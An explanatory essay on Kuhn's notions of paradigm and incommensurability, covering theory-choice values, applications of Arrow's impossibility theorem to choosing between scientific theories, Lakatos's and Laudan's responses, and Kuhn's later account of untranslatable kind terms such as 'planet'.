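# Paradigm incommensurability and the judging of work from a new conceptual framework

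## What did Kuhn mean by a paradigm and by incommensurability?

Incommensurability, in the philosophy of science, is the lack of a common measure between two theories or traditions of research. Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both popularized the term in 1962. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that when one body of theory replaces another, scientists on the two sides disagree about the facts and also about which problems a theory must solve, what their shared words mean, and what they see in the same experiment. He thought that, as a result, neither side can prove its case to the other.

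Kuhn's idea of incommensurability came out of reading Aristotle in the later 1940s, when he was a graduate student in physics and kept meeting passages that looked like nonsense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. This was partly because he took "motion" in the modern sense, as a change of place, whereas Aristotle's *kinesis* also covered growth, alteration and coming into being. When he restored the older meaning, the text suddenly made sense. He gave up physics for history soon afterwards. Ludwik Fleck, a bacteriologist whom Kuhn acknowledged as a forerunner, had already applied the word "incommensurable" to successive concepts of disease in 1935.

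### Paradigms, normal science and revolutions

Kuhn first defined a paradigm as a scientific achievement that a community accepts for a time as the foundation of its further work. His examples include Ptolemy's *Almagest*, Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's chemistry. Each was impressive enough to draw people away from competing schools and left them plenty of problems to work on. Students learn a field by working through such achievements, absorbing its theory, methods and standards together.

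Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, found at least twenty-two uses of "paradigm" in Kuhn's book. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn reduced them to two. The wide sense covers everything that the members of a community share, including their beliefs, values and techniques, while the narrow sense covers only the solved problems that they copy when they tackle new ones. The wide sense is the usual one, in which a paradigm is the theories, model solutions, methods and standards that a scientific community shares and works from. "Framework" is a looser word for the concepts and standards that people use to state and judge any piece of work, including a mathematical proof.

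Optics illustrates the difference a paradigm makes. Before Newton, writers on light belonged to rival schools, and each felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Newton's *Opticks* then persuaded most of them that light consists of particles, so eighteenth-century physicists looked for the pressure those particles would exert on solid bodies. The early wave theorists had no such reason to look for it.

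Kuhn used the term normal science for research that solves problems inside an accepted paradigm without questioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares it to doing a crossword, where the solver expects the puzzle to have a familiar kind of answer that can be found with enough skill. Normal scientists do not look for novelty. Kuhn defended this, arguing that only people who take the foundations of their field for granted will develop a theory precisely enough for its failures to show.

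Such a failure is an anomaly, a result that violates the expectations scientists draw from their paradigm. When important anomalies resist repeated attempts to resolve them, specialists lose confidence in the paradigm, a state Kuhn called a crisis. Astronomers before Copernicus were in such a crisis. They could always remove a given error by adjusting Ptolemy's system of circles, but the system grew complicated much faster than it grew accurate, and an error corrected in one place tended to turn up in another.

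Chemistry in the early 1770s was in a similar condition. Most chemists held that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. But they were finding more and more materials that gain weight when roasted, and they proposed competing changes to the theory to explain this, including the idea that phlogiston has negative weight. By the time Antoine Lavoisier began the experiments that led him to the oxygen theory, there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists working on gases.

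No single anomaly forces scientists to give up a paradigm. Every theory leaves some puzzles unsolved, and Kuhn observed that if any misfit with the evidence were a reason for rejection, scientists would have to reject all theories at all times. Supporters of rival paradigms also disagree about which results are misfits. In an example from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the English chemist Joseph Priestley saw a result as a puzzle that the phlogiston theory had solved, while Lavoisier saw it as evidence against the theory.

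A scientific revolution is an episode in which a community replaces its paradigm, in whole or in part, with an incompatible one. Kuhn thought a revolution could happen in a community of fewer than twenty-five people, and that outsiders might not notice it. In 1969 he conceded that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but is not necessary for one.

### The side and the diagonal

Kuhn borrowed the word "incommensurable" from Greek geometry. At the start of Book X of the *Elements*, Euclid calls magnitudes commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into each, and incommensurable if no unit does. The standard example is the side and diagonal of a square. Suppose some unit fits exactly *n* times into the side and *m* times into the diagonal, and take the largest such unit, so that *n* and *m* have no common factor. By Pythagoras's theorem, *m*² = 2*n*², so *m*² is even, and therefore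 *m* is even. If *m* = 2*k*, then *n*² = 2*k*², so *n* is also even, which contradicts *n* and *m* having no common factor. So no unit, however small, fits both lengths exactly. In *Paradoxes of Impossibility*, Norton treats this as the earliest of a family of paradoxes in which a task looks achievable but is provably impossible.

The side and diagonal of a square can still be compared, though. The diagonal is longer by a factor between 1.41 and 1.42, and a geometer can narrow that range as far as anyone likes. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, Irrationality* presents Greek mathematics as support for Kuhn because it shows that magnitudes without a common measure are still comparable. Many of Kuhn's first readers missed this point, partly because of how he wrote.

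### Gravity and the change of standards

*Incommensurability* (Sankey, 2006) divides incommensurability in science into differences of method, meaning and observation. The difference of method concerns which problems a theory has to solve and what counts as a solution. Kuhn's fullest example is Newton's theory of gravity.

Medieval followers of Aristotle had explained the fall of a stone by its nature, which drove it towards the centre of the universe. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers came to regard such explanations as empty, and Molière mocked them with a doctor who says that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. In the new physics, every explanation had to start from the size, shape, position and motion of small particles, which could act on one another only by contact. This productive rule led Descartes to the problem of what happens when particles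 collide. Huygens, Wren and Wallis took the problem further, and Newton built their results into his laws of motion.

Newton's theory of gravity did not meet the standards of its time, which called for mechanical explanations. It gave a law for the attraction between every two particles of matter but no mechanism by which one could pull on the other, so the attraction counted as an occult quality, no better than explaining a stone's fall by its "nature". Some who accepted the *Principia*, including Newton, looked for a mechanical cause. Others rejected the theory because it had none, and general acceptance on the Continent took more than half a century. Physicists could not work without the *Principia*, but they could not make gravity mechanical either. By the middle of the eighteenth century almost all of them accepted attraction as a basic property of matter, like size and shape, and no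 longer demanded a cause for it. In the 1740s researchers could write of the attractive "virtue" of the electric fluid without being laughed at, as Molière's doctor had been for explaining opium by its "dormitive virtue".

In Kuhn's view, the physicists had changed their standards because the new paradigm required it. He would not call the change a rise or a fall, because he saw no external standard by which to grade it. The change was also reversible, since Einstein's general relativity explained gravitational attraction and so made the old question respectable again.

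The example is less extreme than it may look, because Newton beat his critics on accuracy, which they had no obvious reason to dismiss. Kuhn himself thought that probably the most important reason for Newton's victory was that he predicted astronomical observations with numbers, while his competitors offered only qualitative explanations. His critics faulted him by a standard that was later abandoned, and the two sides did not agree on how much accuracy was worth if it meant accepting an unexplained force.

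Philosophers now use the term "Kuhn loss" for the disappearance, after a revolution, of problems or explanations that the older science considered important. In the case of gravity a question disappeared, while in chemistry an explanation did. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do by treating each metal as an ore combined with phlogiston, which gave all metals their common properties. Lavoisier's chemistry had no substitute for this explanation, and during much of the nineteenth century chemists did not hold it against a theory that it failed to explain the qualities of compounds. Quantum mechanics eventually allowed chemists to explain such qualities, so this loss too was temporary.

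The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kuhn reports his view that a community will give up some of an older theory's qualitative explanations, but that the successor must keep nearly all of its power to solve quantitative problems. The abandonment of phlogiston fits this view well, since the theory had given chemists an explanation of why metals are alike but no settled account of the weights.

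### Changed concepts and changed perception

Scientists who adopt a new theory keep using the old words, but with different meanings. Ptolemy classed the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. The meaning of "earth" also changed, because part of what people had meant by it was a fixed position. Kuhn therefore judged that those who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moves were neither just wrong nor quite wrong. "Mass" is a subtler case. In Newton's physics the total mass never changes, while in Einstein's physics, mass and energy can convert into each other. Physicists may measure both kinds of mass in the same way at low speeds, but Kuhn held that they are still different quantities.

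The strangest part of Kuhn's claim is that scientists in different paradigms see different things. An Aristotelian who watched a heavy body swing on a chain saw an object falling with difficulty to its natural place of rest. Galileo saw a pendulum, a body that comes close to repeating the same motion for ever. Kuhn did not think that Galileo had simply looked more carefully. Galileo reported more regularity than a pendulum really has, claiming that the time of the swing does not depend on its width, even for swings as wide as ninety degrees.

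In a similar case from astronomy, observers recorded a star at least seventeen times between 1690 and 1781 at positions that Uranus must have occupied. In 1781 William Herschel noticed that the object had a disc and moved. He announced that it was a comet, and several months passed before anyone proposed that it was a planet.

Kuhn supported this strand with a 1949 psychology experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman very briefly showed people a series of playing cards, including impossible ones such as a red six of spades. Most subjects named the odd cards as ordinary ones without hesitation. Even at forty times the average exposure needed to recognize a normal card, subjects got more than a tenth of the odd cards wrong.

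Kuhn wrote that such experiments are suggestive but do not establish that trained scientists observe in the same way. The experimenter knows which card is on the table, whereas nobody in research is in that position. He nevertheless concluded from these cases that scientists in rival paradigms practise their trades "in different worlds", a phrase he said he could not explain further, though he insisted that they look at the same things. The historical examples fit the more modest claim that people are slow to recognise things for which they have no category just as well, and his points about gravity and the meaning of "planet" do not depend on anything stronger.

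### What Kuhn denied

Critics took the book to say that scientists in rival paradigms cannot communicate at all, and that they choose between theories for personal reasons. Some of its wording makes this reading easy. Kuhn compared a change of paradigm to a conversion that nobody can force, and wrote that there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". He rejected both charges in the 1969 postscript.

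Kuhn explained that he meant only that a dispute between paradigms cannot be settled like a mathematical proof. In a proof, the parties agree on the premises and rules beforehand, so whoever makes a mistake must eventually admit it. In a dispute between paradigms, the premises themselves are in question, so the parties have to persuade each other. There are still good reasons for being persuaded, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, but two scientists can share these values and weigh them differently without either making a mistake.

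Kuhn thought that incommensurable theories can still be compared. Even in the 1962 text, he wrote that it makes good sense to ask which of two competing theories fits the facts better, and that few chemists took more than a decade to choose Lavoisier's theory over Priestley's. He advised people whose communication has failed to act as translators by finding the words that cause trouble, then using the large vocabulary they still share to work out what the other side would say about the same thing.

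Kuhn also believed that science progresses. He thought an uncommitted observer could tell which of two theories in the same line of descent came later by the accuracy of its predictions and the number of problems it solves. But he declined to say that the later theory is closer to the truth, because he saw no way to compare the entities a theory describes with what is "really there" except from within some theory. That position goes well beyond anything in the gravity case, and a reader can accept Kuhn's history without it.

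### One claim becomes two

Each of the three strands can be accepted or rejected separately, and Kuhn himself came to separate some of them. According to Sankey, Kuhn's later work treats incommensurability as a matter of meaning and variation in the standards of appraisal as a separate issue. McDowell (2025) notes that Sankey and other readers think this later version avoids some of the more unpalatable consequences that critics had found in the original. Philosophers accordingly distinguish two theses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents together in its entry on incommensurability.

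Methodological incommensurability is the lack of shared, neutral standards for deciding which of two theories is better. Scientists must weigh values when they compare theories, and the weights change over time. Taxonomic incommensurability is a failure of translation that arises because two theories sort the same things into conflicting kinds, as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's did with the sun and the earth. It affects only a cluster of terms that scientists define through one another. Feyerabend's version of incommensurability was about meaning from the start. The division into methodological and taxonomic kinds does not treat changed perception as a separate thesis.

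The methodological thesis concerns the standards people use to judge a piece of work, while the taxonomic thesis concerns whether they understand it, and these problems need different remedies. A follower of Descartes could have fully understood Newton's theory and still rejected it because it gave no cause for attraction. Explaining Newton's terms further would not have answered that objection. People who called Copernicus mad were rejecting a claim he had not made, so a patient explanation of what he meant by "earth" and "motion" could have helped.

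Kuhn described scientists who first met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age and found the arguments for it wholly convincing, but never learned to think in it. He wrote that they could use the new theory only as foreigners who depend on the natives already there.

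## Can shared standards settle a choice between rival frameworks?

Complaints about Kuhn continued after his 1969 postscript. In 1970 Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, wrote that Kuhn had made scientific revolutions a matter for "mob psychology". Kuhn gave his fullest answer in a 1977 essay, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. He called such accounts of his view a total misunderstanding, described at length the standards he thought all scientists share, and explained why these standards can leave a choice between theories open.

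### Five values

Kuhn named five characteristics of a good theory, but did not claim that the list was complete. An accurate theory has consequences that agree with existing experiments and observations. A consistent theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related parts of nature. A theory has broad scope if its consequences reach well beyond the observations it was first meant to explain, and it is simple if it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated and confused. A fruitful theory leads to new phenomena or to previously unnoticed relationships among known ones. Kuhn thought fruitfulness was less standard than the other four, but especially important in scientists' actual decisions.

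He agreed with traditional philosophers of science that these criteria play a vital role. But each criterion is imprecise, so people can reasonably differ about how to apply it to a given case, and the criteria often conflict.

Even accuracy, which Kuhn thought came closest to being decisive, can favor different theories depending on which facts they explain. In the dispute over phlogiston, a chemist who cared only about accuracy still had to decide whether it mattered more to explain the weights of substances or the similarity of the metals.

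Kuhn therefore said that the criteria work as values that influence a decision, not as rules that dictate it to anyone who applies them correctly. He compared them to proverbs such as "Look before you leap" and "He who hesitates is lost." These two conflict, so people who believe both may act differently in the same situation, but the proverbs still affect what they do.

Kuhn thought it was useful to science that scientists apply shared standards differently. Most new theories fail, and even a good one has few results at the start. If every scientist followed the same strict rule, nobody would work on a new theory long enough to find out whether it was any good. If they all followed the same lenient rule, they would abandon a working theory whenever a new one appeared. When scientists judge differently, a few develop the new theory while the rest continue with the old one, which spreads the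 community's risk.

Spreading risk is a good reason to want disagreement about what to work on. It is a weaker reason to think that different beliefs are equally reasonable, because scientists could all agree that the old theory is more likely to be true while some of them work on the new one.

*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word "values" because it suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely. Two people can hold opposite values without either being wrong, unlike two people who disagree about a fact. The objection is strong for accuracy, since anyone who wants to know what the world is like has to care whether a theory agrees with observation. It is weaker when the question is how much accuracy to give up for a gain in simplicity.

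### Ptolemy and Copernicus in 1543

Kuhn used the choice between Ptolemy's and Copernicus's astronomical systems to show how the criteria work in practice. Ptolemy's system, from the second century, put a stationary earth at the centre, and it was still the established one when Copernicus published his sun-centred system in 1543.

Copernicus's predictions were only as accurate as Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised the theory, more than sixty years after Copernicus died.

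Ptolemy's system clearly did better on consistency. Both systems were internally consistent, but a stationary earth at the centre was essential to the physics of the day, which explained how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds move slowly across the sky. Copernicus contradicted all of this and had no new physics to replace it.

Which theory is simpler depends on what one counts. Astronomers' regular work was calculating where a planet would be on a given date, and Copernicus's system did not reduce that labour. It did need fewer circles to explain why planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards against the stars. Ptolemy gave each planet a second circle, whose centre travelled round the first. In Copernicus's system one circle per planet is enough to explain the general pattern, because the effect comes from the earth and the planet moving round the sun at different speeds.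 Kuhn judged this kind of simplicity vital to the choices of Kepler and Galileo, although it was not the kind that came most naturally to professional astronomers.

Kuhn did not score the systems on his other two criteria, scope and fruitfulness. Copernicus's system had a modest advantage in scope because it fixed the relative distances of the planets from the sun, which Ptolemy's could not do without extra assumptions. Fruitfulness proved to be its greatest strength, but nobody could have known this in 1543, more than sixty years before Kepler's laws and Galileo's discoveries with the telescope.

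An astronomer of 1543 had good reasons to stay with Ptolemy. Kuhn pointed out that if nobody had found reasons other than accuracy to choose the sun-centred system, nobody would have made it accurate, and Copernicus's work might have been forgotten.

### Changing the weights

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, suggests splitting a vague criterion such as "simplicity" into precise ones, in this case the number of circles and the labour of calculation. Astronomers can then agree about how each system does on both, but they still have to decide how much each criterion matters. Okasha therefore regards weighting as a more fundamental difficulty than ambiguity.

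Two scientists could agree on how an old and a new theory score out of ten on three criteria and still choose different theories, because one gives the most weight to accuracy and the other to fruitfulness.

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Fruitfulness | Old theory's total | New theory's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old theory's score | 8 | 9 | 3 | | |
| New theory's score | 6 | 4 | 9 | | |
| Cautious scientist's weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
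| Adventurous scientist's weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

The cautious scientist gives the old theory 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.3 and the new one 6.0. The adventurous scientist uses the same scores and favors the new theory, and neither has misapplied the criteria.

The shared scores still limit what a scientist can reasonably conclude. If the weights are *a* for accuracy, *c* for consistency and *f* for fruitfulness, the old theory leads by 2*a* + 5*c* − 6*f*. When the weights add up to 1, the old theory wins whenever *f* is below 0.25, and the new theory wins whenever *f* is above about 0.45. Between those values, the result depends on how the scientist divides the remaining weight between accuracy and consistency. If one theory scored higher on every criterion, which is called dominance, it would win whatever the weights.

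Scores also change as people work on a theory. Suppose someone improves the new theory's accuracy from 6 to 9, roughly as Kepler did for Copernicus's theory. The cautious scientist's total for it rises to 7.5, just above the old theory's 7.3, and the two scientists now agree although neither has changed their weights. Kuhn's account needs something like this to explain why scientific disputes end. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* identifies consensus formation as a problem for his view, since the freedom to weigh values differently explains disagreement much more easily than agreement.

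### Criteria in place of voters

Using the invented scores means assuming that a point of accuracy is comparable to a point of fruitfulness. Often scientists can say only that one theory is simpler or more accurate than another, not by how much. Okasha asked what happens if they have only these rankings.

He noticed that this problem has the same form as an election. Voters rank candidates, and an electoral rule turns their rankings into one overall result. In theory choice, the theories take the place of the candidates and the criteria take the place of the voters. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow had proposed four conditions that any reasonable electoral rule should meet. Okasha restated them for theories:

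- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria happen to be.
- Weak Pareto: if one theory is better than another on every criterion, it comes out better overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on where a third theory stands.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single criterion such that a theory that is better on it always comes out better overall.

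Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are at least three candidates, although each condition looks hard to reject. The proof also applies to choices between theories.

Majority rule shows how things go wrong. Suppose that three invented theories, A, B and C, have these rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
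| Scope | C | A | B |

Theory A is better than theory B on accuracy and scope, B is better than theory C on accuracy and simplicity, and C is better than A on simplicity and scope. Each theory beats one rival by two criteria to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so there is no best theory and no overall ranking.

Awarding points for each place avoids the circle but breaks the independence condition. Suppose a theory gets two points for coming first on a criterion and one for coming second. On three of Kuhn's five criteria the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, A, C. A has eight points and B has seven. Now suppose the order on those two criteria is B, C, A instead. A has only six points and B still has seven. A and B still compare the same way on every criterion, but the overall verdict has reversed because C now ranks above A on two of them.

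Rules that treat all pairs of theories alike help show why every rule fails. Morreau (2013) considers such rules in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, where he adapts a short proof of the theorem. If theory *t* is better than theory *s* on every criterion, *t* comes out ahead overall. We can then reverse the comparison on one criterion at a time, in any order, until *s* is better on all of them and comes out ahead. At some point a single reversal ends *t*'s lead. Suppose it is the one on simplicity.

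Take any two theories *a* and *c*, with *c* simpler than *a*. Add a third theory *b* that lies between them in simplicity, ranks above both on every criterion earlier in the order, and ranks below both on every later one. The comparison of *a* with *b* matches that of *t* with *s* just after the reversal on simplicity, so *a* does not come out ahead of *b*. The comparison of *c* with *b* matches that of *t* with *s* just before the reversal, so *c* comes out ahead of *b*. Therefore *c* comes out ahead of *a*, whatever their order on the other criteria, so simplicity is a dictator.

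If Arrow's theorem applies to science, Kuhn's problem is worse than he thought. Kuhn held that there are many acceptable rules for choosing a theory and no way to single out the right one, whereas Arrow's theorem would imply that there are no acceptable rules. Okasha stresses that these conclusions are incompatible, although people might express either by saying that there is "no algorithm" for theory choice.

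### Ways round the theorem

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two theories, where majority rule works well, and Kuhn's own examples mostly pair one old theory with one new one. But Okasha does not think this solves the problem, because scientists often have more options. Climate researchers, for example, compare many models. Even in astronomy there were three systems to choose from after 1588, when Tycho Brahe proposed that the planets go round the sun while the sun goes round the earth.

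A strict empiricist might allow accuracy to be a dictator and use the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha's main objection is that measurements contain errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can match every error in the existing data, but will then predict new data badly. Scientists who care about long-run accuracy therefore have reason to accept a slightly worse fit in return for a simpler theory.

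Okasha thinks the most promising way out comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A ranking shows which candidate a voter prefers but not how strongly, and it does not allow one voter's gain to be compared with another's loss. Sen showed that reasonable rules become possible again with more information, but knowing the strength of each preference is not enough without some comparison between people. Choosing between theories likewise requires some comparison between criteria, such as whether a gain in accuracy outweighs a loss in simplicity.

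Some scientific methods already take into account how much theories differ on each criterion, as well as how they rank. In Bayesian reasoning, the support for a theory is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives the evidence. Suppose that one theory has a prior probability of 0.6 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.2, while another has 0.3 and 0.5. The second is ahead, by 0.15 to 0.12. If the second gave the evidence a probability of only 0.3, it would be behind, by 0.09 to 0.12. In both cases the second theory ranks lower on prior probability and higher on the probability it gives the evidence, so the rankings alone do not determine which theory has more support.

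Statisticians have a similar method for choosing between curves drawn through scattered data. The Akaike criterion takes the logarithm of the probability that a curve gives to the data and subtracts a fixed penalty of one for each adjustable number in the equation. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and a parabola has three, so the parabola scores higher only if its better fit adds more than one to the logarithm.

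Okasha found that this way out leads back to Kuhn's view that shared criteria don't determine a single rule for choosing between theories. Once scientists can compare gains and losses across criteria, many different rules satisfy the conditions. Bayesians and supporters of the Akaike criterion argue that their own rule is the right one, but Okasha left open whether their arguments succeed.

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, thinks that scientists rarely have the extra information. When biologists debated in the 1940s whether genes consist of protein or DNA, neither theory had adjustable parameters to count. Scientists can say that Lavoisier's theory was more fruitful than Priestley's, but they can't meaningfully say that the gap was wider than the one between two theories of motion. Stegenga also doubts that Bayesian reasoning helps, because if simplicity and scope affect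 a theory's prior probability, somebody has to combine them into a number, and Arrow's problem returns.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replied that he and Stegenga hardly disagree, since he had never claimed that the richer information is always available. But he corrected Stegenga on one point, arguing that two criteria do not need to share a scale. If each has its own scale with a true zero and no negative values, scientists can avoid the impossibility by comparing percentage changes, such as a 15 per cent gain in accuracy against a 10 per cent loss of scope.

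Okasha had already conceded that scientists may be limited to rankings in the large choices that interested Kuhn. In those cases, the better reply to the theorem is usually that scientists are choosing between only two theories.

Morreau argued that one condition of Arrow's theorem, unrestricted domain, makes no sense for some criteria. A voter who prefers one candidate might have preferred another, but if one theory has fewer adjustable numbers than another, this could not have been otherwise. A rule for choosing theories therefore does not need to handle impossible rankings.

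With seven theories and two criteria, an unrestricted domain contains more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings. In Morreau's small model of science, where theories are sets of possible worlds, at most 511 combinations can occur.

The argument does not cover all of Kuhn's criteria. Fit with the data depends on what the data turn out to be. Consistency with accepted physics also depends on what scientists discover, and it favoured Ptolemy in 1543 but the sun-centred system after Newton.

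Okasha accepted that he had overlooked this point but did not think it removed the threat, because mathematicians have proved similar impossibility results for smaller sets of rankings. The economist John Weymark partly settled the case of two criteria, one fixed and one free to vary. If neither criterion has ties, acceptable rules exist, but among any three theories, a single criterion always decides the outcome for at least one pair.

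Morreau also proved that if a field's theories are varied enough, any rule that respects weak Pareto and weighs the criteria in the same way for every pair of theories has a dictator. He did not claim that theories in real sciences are this varied. He also saw no reason why fit and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics, so a scientist could reasonably avoid the result by weighing them differently in different fields.

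A more recent proposal replaces rankings with grades. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) has scientists mark each theory on each criterion with a word such as "Good" or "Fair", as referees do with grant applications. A theory's overall grade is its middle one, and the grades on either side of it break ties. He gives Ptolemy "Good" for accuracy, "Good" for consistency and "Fair" for simplicity, and Copernicus "Good", "Bad" and "Very Good". Both have a middle grade of "Good", and Ptolemy wins because his other two grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins.

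This method avoids Arrow's result because grades carry more information than a ranking. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* had earlier proposed a similar solution. Both require "Good" to mean the same for simplicity as for accuracy, so Stegenga's doubts about comparing criteria apply to them too. Boyer-Kassem also lets each scientist weight the criteria, so his method shows exactly how Kuhn's two astronomers could disagree but does not settle which of them is right.

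The theorem rules out methods that use only rankings, when there are three or more theories and the rankings can vary widely enough. It therefore does not show that choosing between theories is irrational. When those conditions do not hold, scientists have several defensible ways to weigh the same criteria, as Kuhn described.

### Could a whole community choose badly?

Kuhn's account of the five values answers the charge of mob psychology if the charge is that individual scientists have no reasons for their choices. But where no rule can settle a choice, Kuhn trusted the collective judgement of trained specialists and asked what better criterion there could be than the decision of the group. Lakatos wanted to be able to say that the group had chosen badly. Specialists can agree because of good arguments or because of fashion and patronage, and their agreement alone does not show which.

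Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of related theories, which he called a research programme. A programme is progressive if changes to it lead to successful predictions of new facts, and degenerating if the changes only patch it up after each failure. With Elie Zahar, he argued that Copernicus was already ahead in 1543. The backward motions of the planets followed from the basic layout of Copernicus's system, while Ptolemy had added circles to produce them.

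Lakatos's standard does not depend on majority opinion, but it gives fruitfulness far more weight than Kuhn's other values, and an astronomer who cared more about consistency with physics could have rejected it. Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating programme can recover and that a scientist may reasonably stay with one while admitting its poor record, so he could not say when loyalty to an old theory becomes irrational. Kuhn had made a similar point about Priestley, whom he thought unreasonable for resisting the oxygen theory as long as he did, though he held that historians would find no point at which that resistance became unscientific.

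### Laudan's piecemeal model

In *Science and Values* (1984), the American philosopher Larry Laudan considered whether scientists can argue rationally about the standards themselves. According to Laudan, earlier philosophers held that scientists settle disagreements about theories by appealing to methods, and disagreements about methods by appealing to the aims of science. On this view, nobody can settle a disagreement about aims, because there is nothing above them to appeal to. As Laudan read him, Kuhn added that a new paradigm replaces theories, methods and aims all at once, leaving its supporters and opponents with no common ground.

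Laudan rejected both ideas. He argued that theories, methods and aims can each be used to criticise the others. Drug trials are one of his examples of how a discovery about the world can change a method. Doctors once tested a drug by giving it to patients and seeing whether they recovered. When researchers learned that patients often improve after taking any pill, they began giving some patients a dummy. When they learned that doctors' expectations also influence the results, they stopped telling the doctors which patients had the real drug. The aim of finding out whether the drug works stayed the same and gave researchers a reason to change their method.

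Scientists can criticize aims too. They can object that an aim is impossible to achieve, or that nobody could tell whether they had achieved it. They can also point out that the theories their colleagues most admire do not serve the aim those colleagues claim to have.

If theories, methods and aims change at different times, scientists can use the parts that have stayed the same to judge the part that is changing. A historian who compares only the beginning and end of the process will see that everything is different and may wrongly conclude that it all changed at once.

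One of Laudan's cases is the eighteenth-century dispute over invisible matter. Many followers of Newton held that science should be limited to observations and generalisations from them, but by mid-century several prominent theories broke this rule. Benjamin Franklin explained electricity by an invisible fluid. The English physician David Hartley explained sensation by vibrations of tiny particles in the nerves, and Georges-Louis Le Sage of Geneva explained gravity by streams of unseen particles that push bodies together.

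Critics objected that nobody could reach theories about hidden causes by generalising from observations. Hartley and Le Sage defended a different method, in which a scientist guesses at a hidden cause and then checks whether its consequences agree with what people observe. By the 1830s, leading writers on scientific method such as John Herschel and William Whewell accepted versions of this method, and scientists were more willing to treat knowledge of hidden causes as a proper aim.

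The case supports Laudan's claim that change is piecemeal. The new theories appeared while the official aims and methods were still in place, and the argument about method came later. Both sides agreed throughout that a theory's consequences must match observation.

This case gives less support to the idea that criticism forces a particular conclusion. A strict Newtonian who noticed the conflict between the new theories and the old aim could have abandoned the theories instead of the aim, as many critics at first recommended. Laudan accepted that more than one set of aims can survive criticism. The new method also did not guarantee truth, since physicists came to reject Le Sage's theory of gravity.

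Kuhn's own example of Newton's gravity also fits Laudan's model better than the idea that everything changes at once. Physicists used the theory for decades before they dropped the demand for a mechanical cause, and by then it had a long record of successful predictions that no mechanical theory had matched. A critic in 1690 could appeal to the accepted aims of science, and most of that record did not yet exist.

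## If the terms of two theories do not translate, can the theories still be compared?

People can argue productively about aims and weights only if they understand each other's claims. Much of Kuhn's later work was about cases where they do not. In 1969 he advised scientists to act as translators when communication between them failed, but he later decided that "translation" was the wrong word for what they need to do. *The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn, 1990) explains why translation fails in cases of taxonomic incommensurability.

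### Why Ptolemy's followers could not say that planets go round the sun

Kuhn's later thesis is about kind terms, which are roughly nouns that name a kind of thing, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". Under his no-overlap principle, two kind terms cannot apply to the same thing unless one kind includes the other. A spaniel can be both a dog and a mammal, because all dogs are mammals, but nothing is both a dog and a cat. If people found an animal that was both, they would have to redraw part of their classification, not just add a word. Naturalists faced a similar problem with the duck-billed platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, and could call it a mammal only by changing what it takes to be a mammal.

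Ptolemy and Copernicus both used "planet" as a kind term, but for different sets of bodies.

| Body | Planet for Ptolemy | Planet for Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Yes | Yes |
| Sun | Yes | No |
| Moon | Yes | No |
| Earth | No | Yes |

Ptolemy's followers counted the sun, but not the earth, as a planet. In their terms, Copernicus's claim that planets travel around the sun implies that the sun travels around itself. It also leaves out the earth's motion, which was the most controversial part of the theory.

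Astronomers could not keep the old word "planet" and add a new one, say "circler", for the six bodies Copernicus counted as planets without breaking the no-overlap principle. Mars would be both a planet and a circler, and neither kind includes the other. Kuhn held this principle because people who use a kind term expect its members to behave alike. Someone who classes Mars as a planet in Ptolemy's sense expects it to go round the earth, and someone who classes it as a circler expects it to go round the sun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, astronomers therefore had to replace the old concepts and could not just supplement them.

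A follower of Ptolemy could still say, using only the old vocabulary, that Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn travel around the sun. That sentence covers every planet Copernicus knew, but it is a list rather than a law. Once astronomers had decided that the object Herschel found in 1781, now called Uranus, was a planet, those with Copernicus's concept of a planet had a reason to expect it to orbit the sun. The list would have given them no such reason, because it covers only the six planets it names.

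Ordinary languages differ in the same way. Kuhn borrowed an example from the linguist John Lyons, who pointed out that French has no equivalent of "the cat sat on the mat". French speakers call some mats *tapis*, others *paillasson* and others *carpette*. They can describe any particular cat on a mat, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the cases where the English one is.

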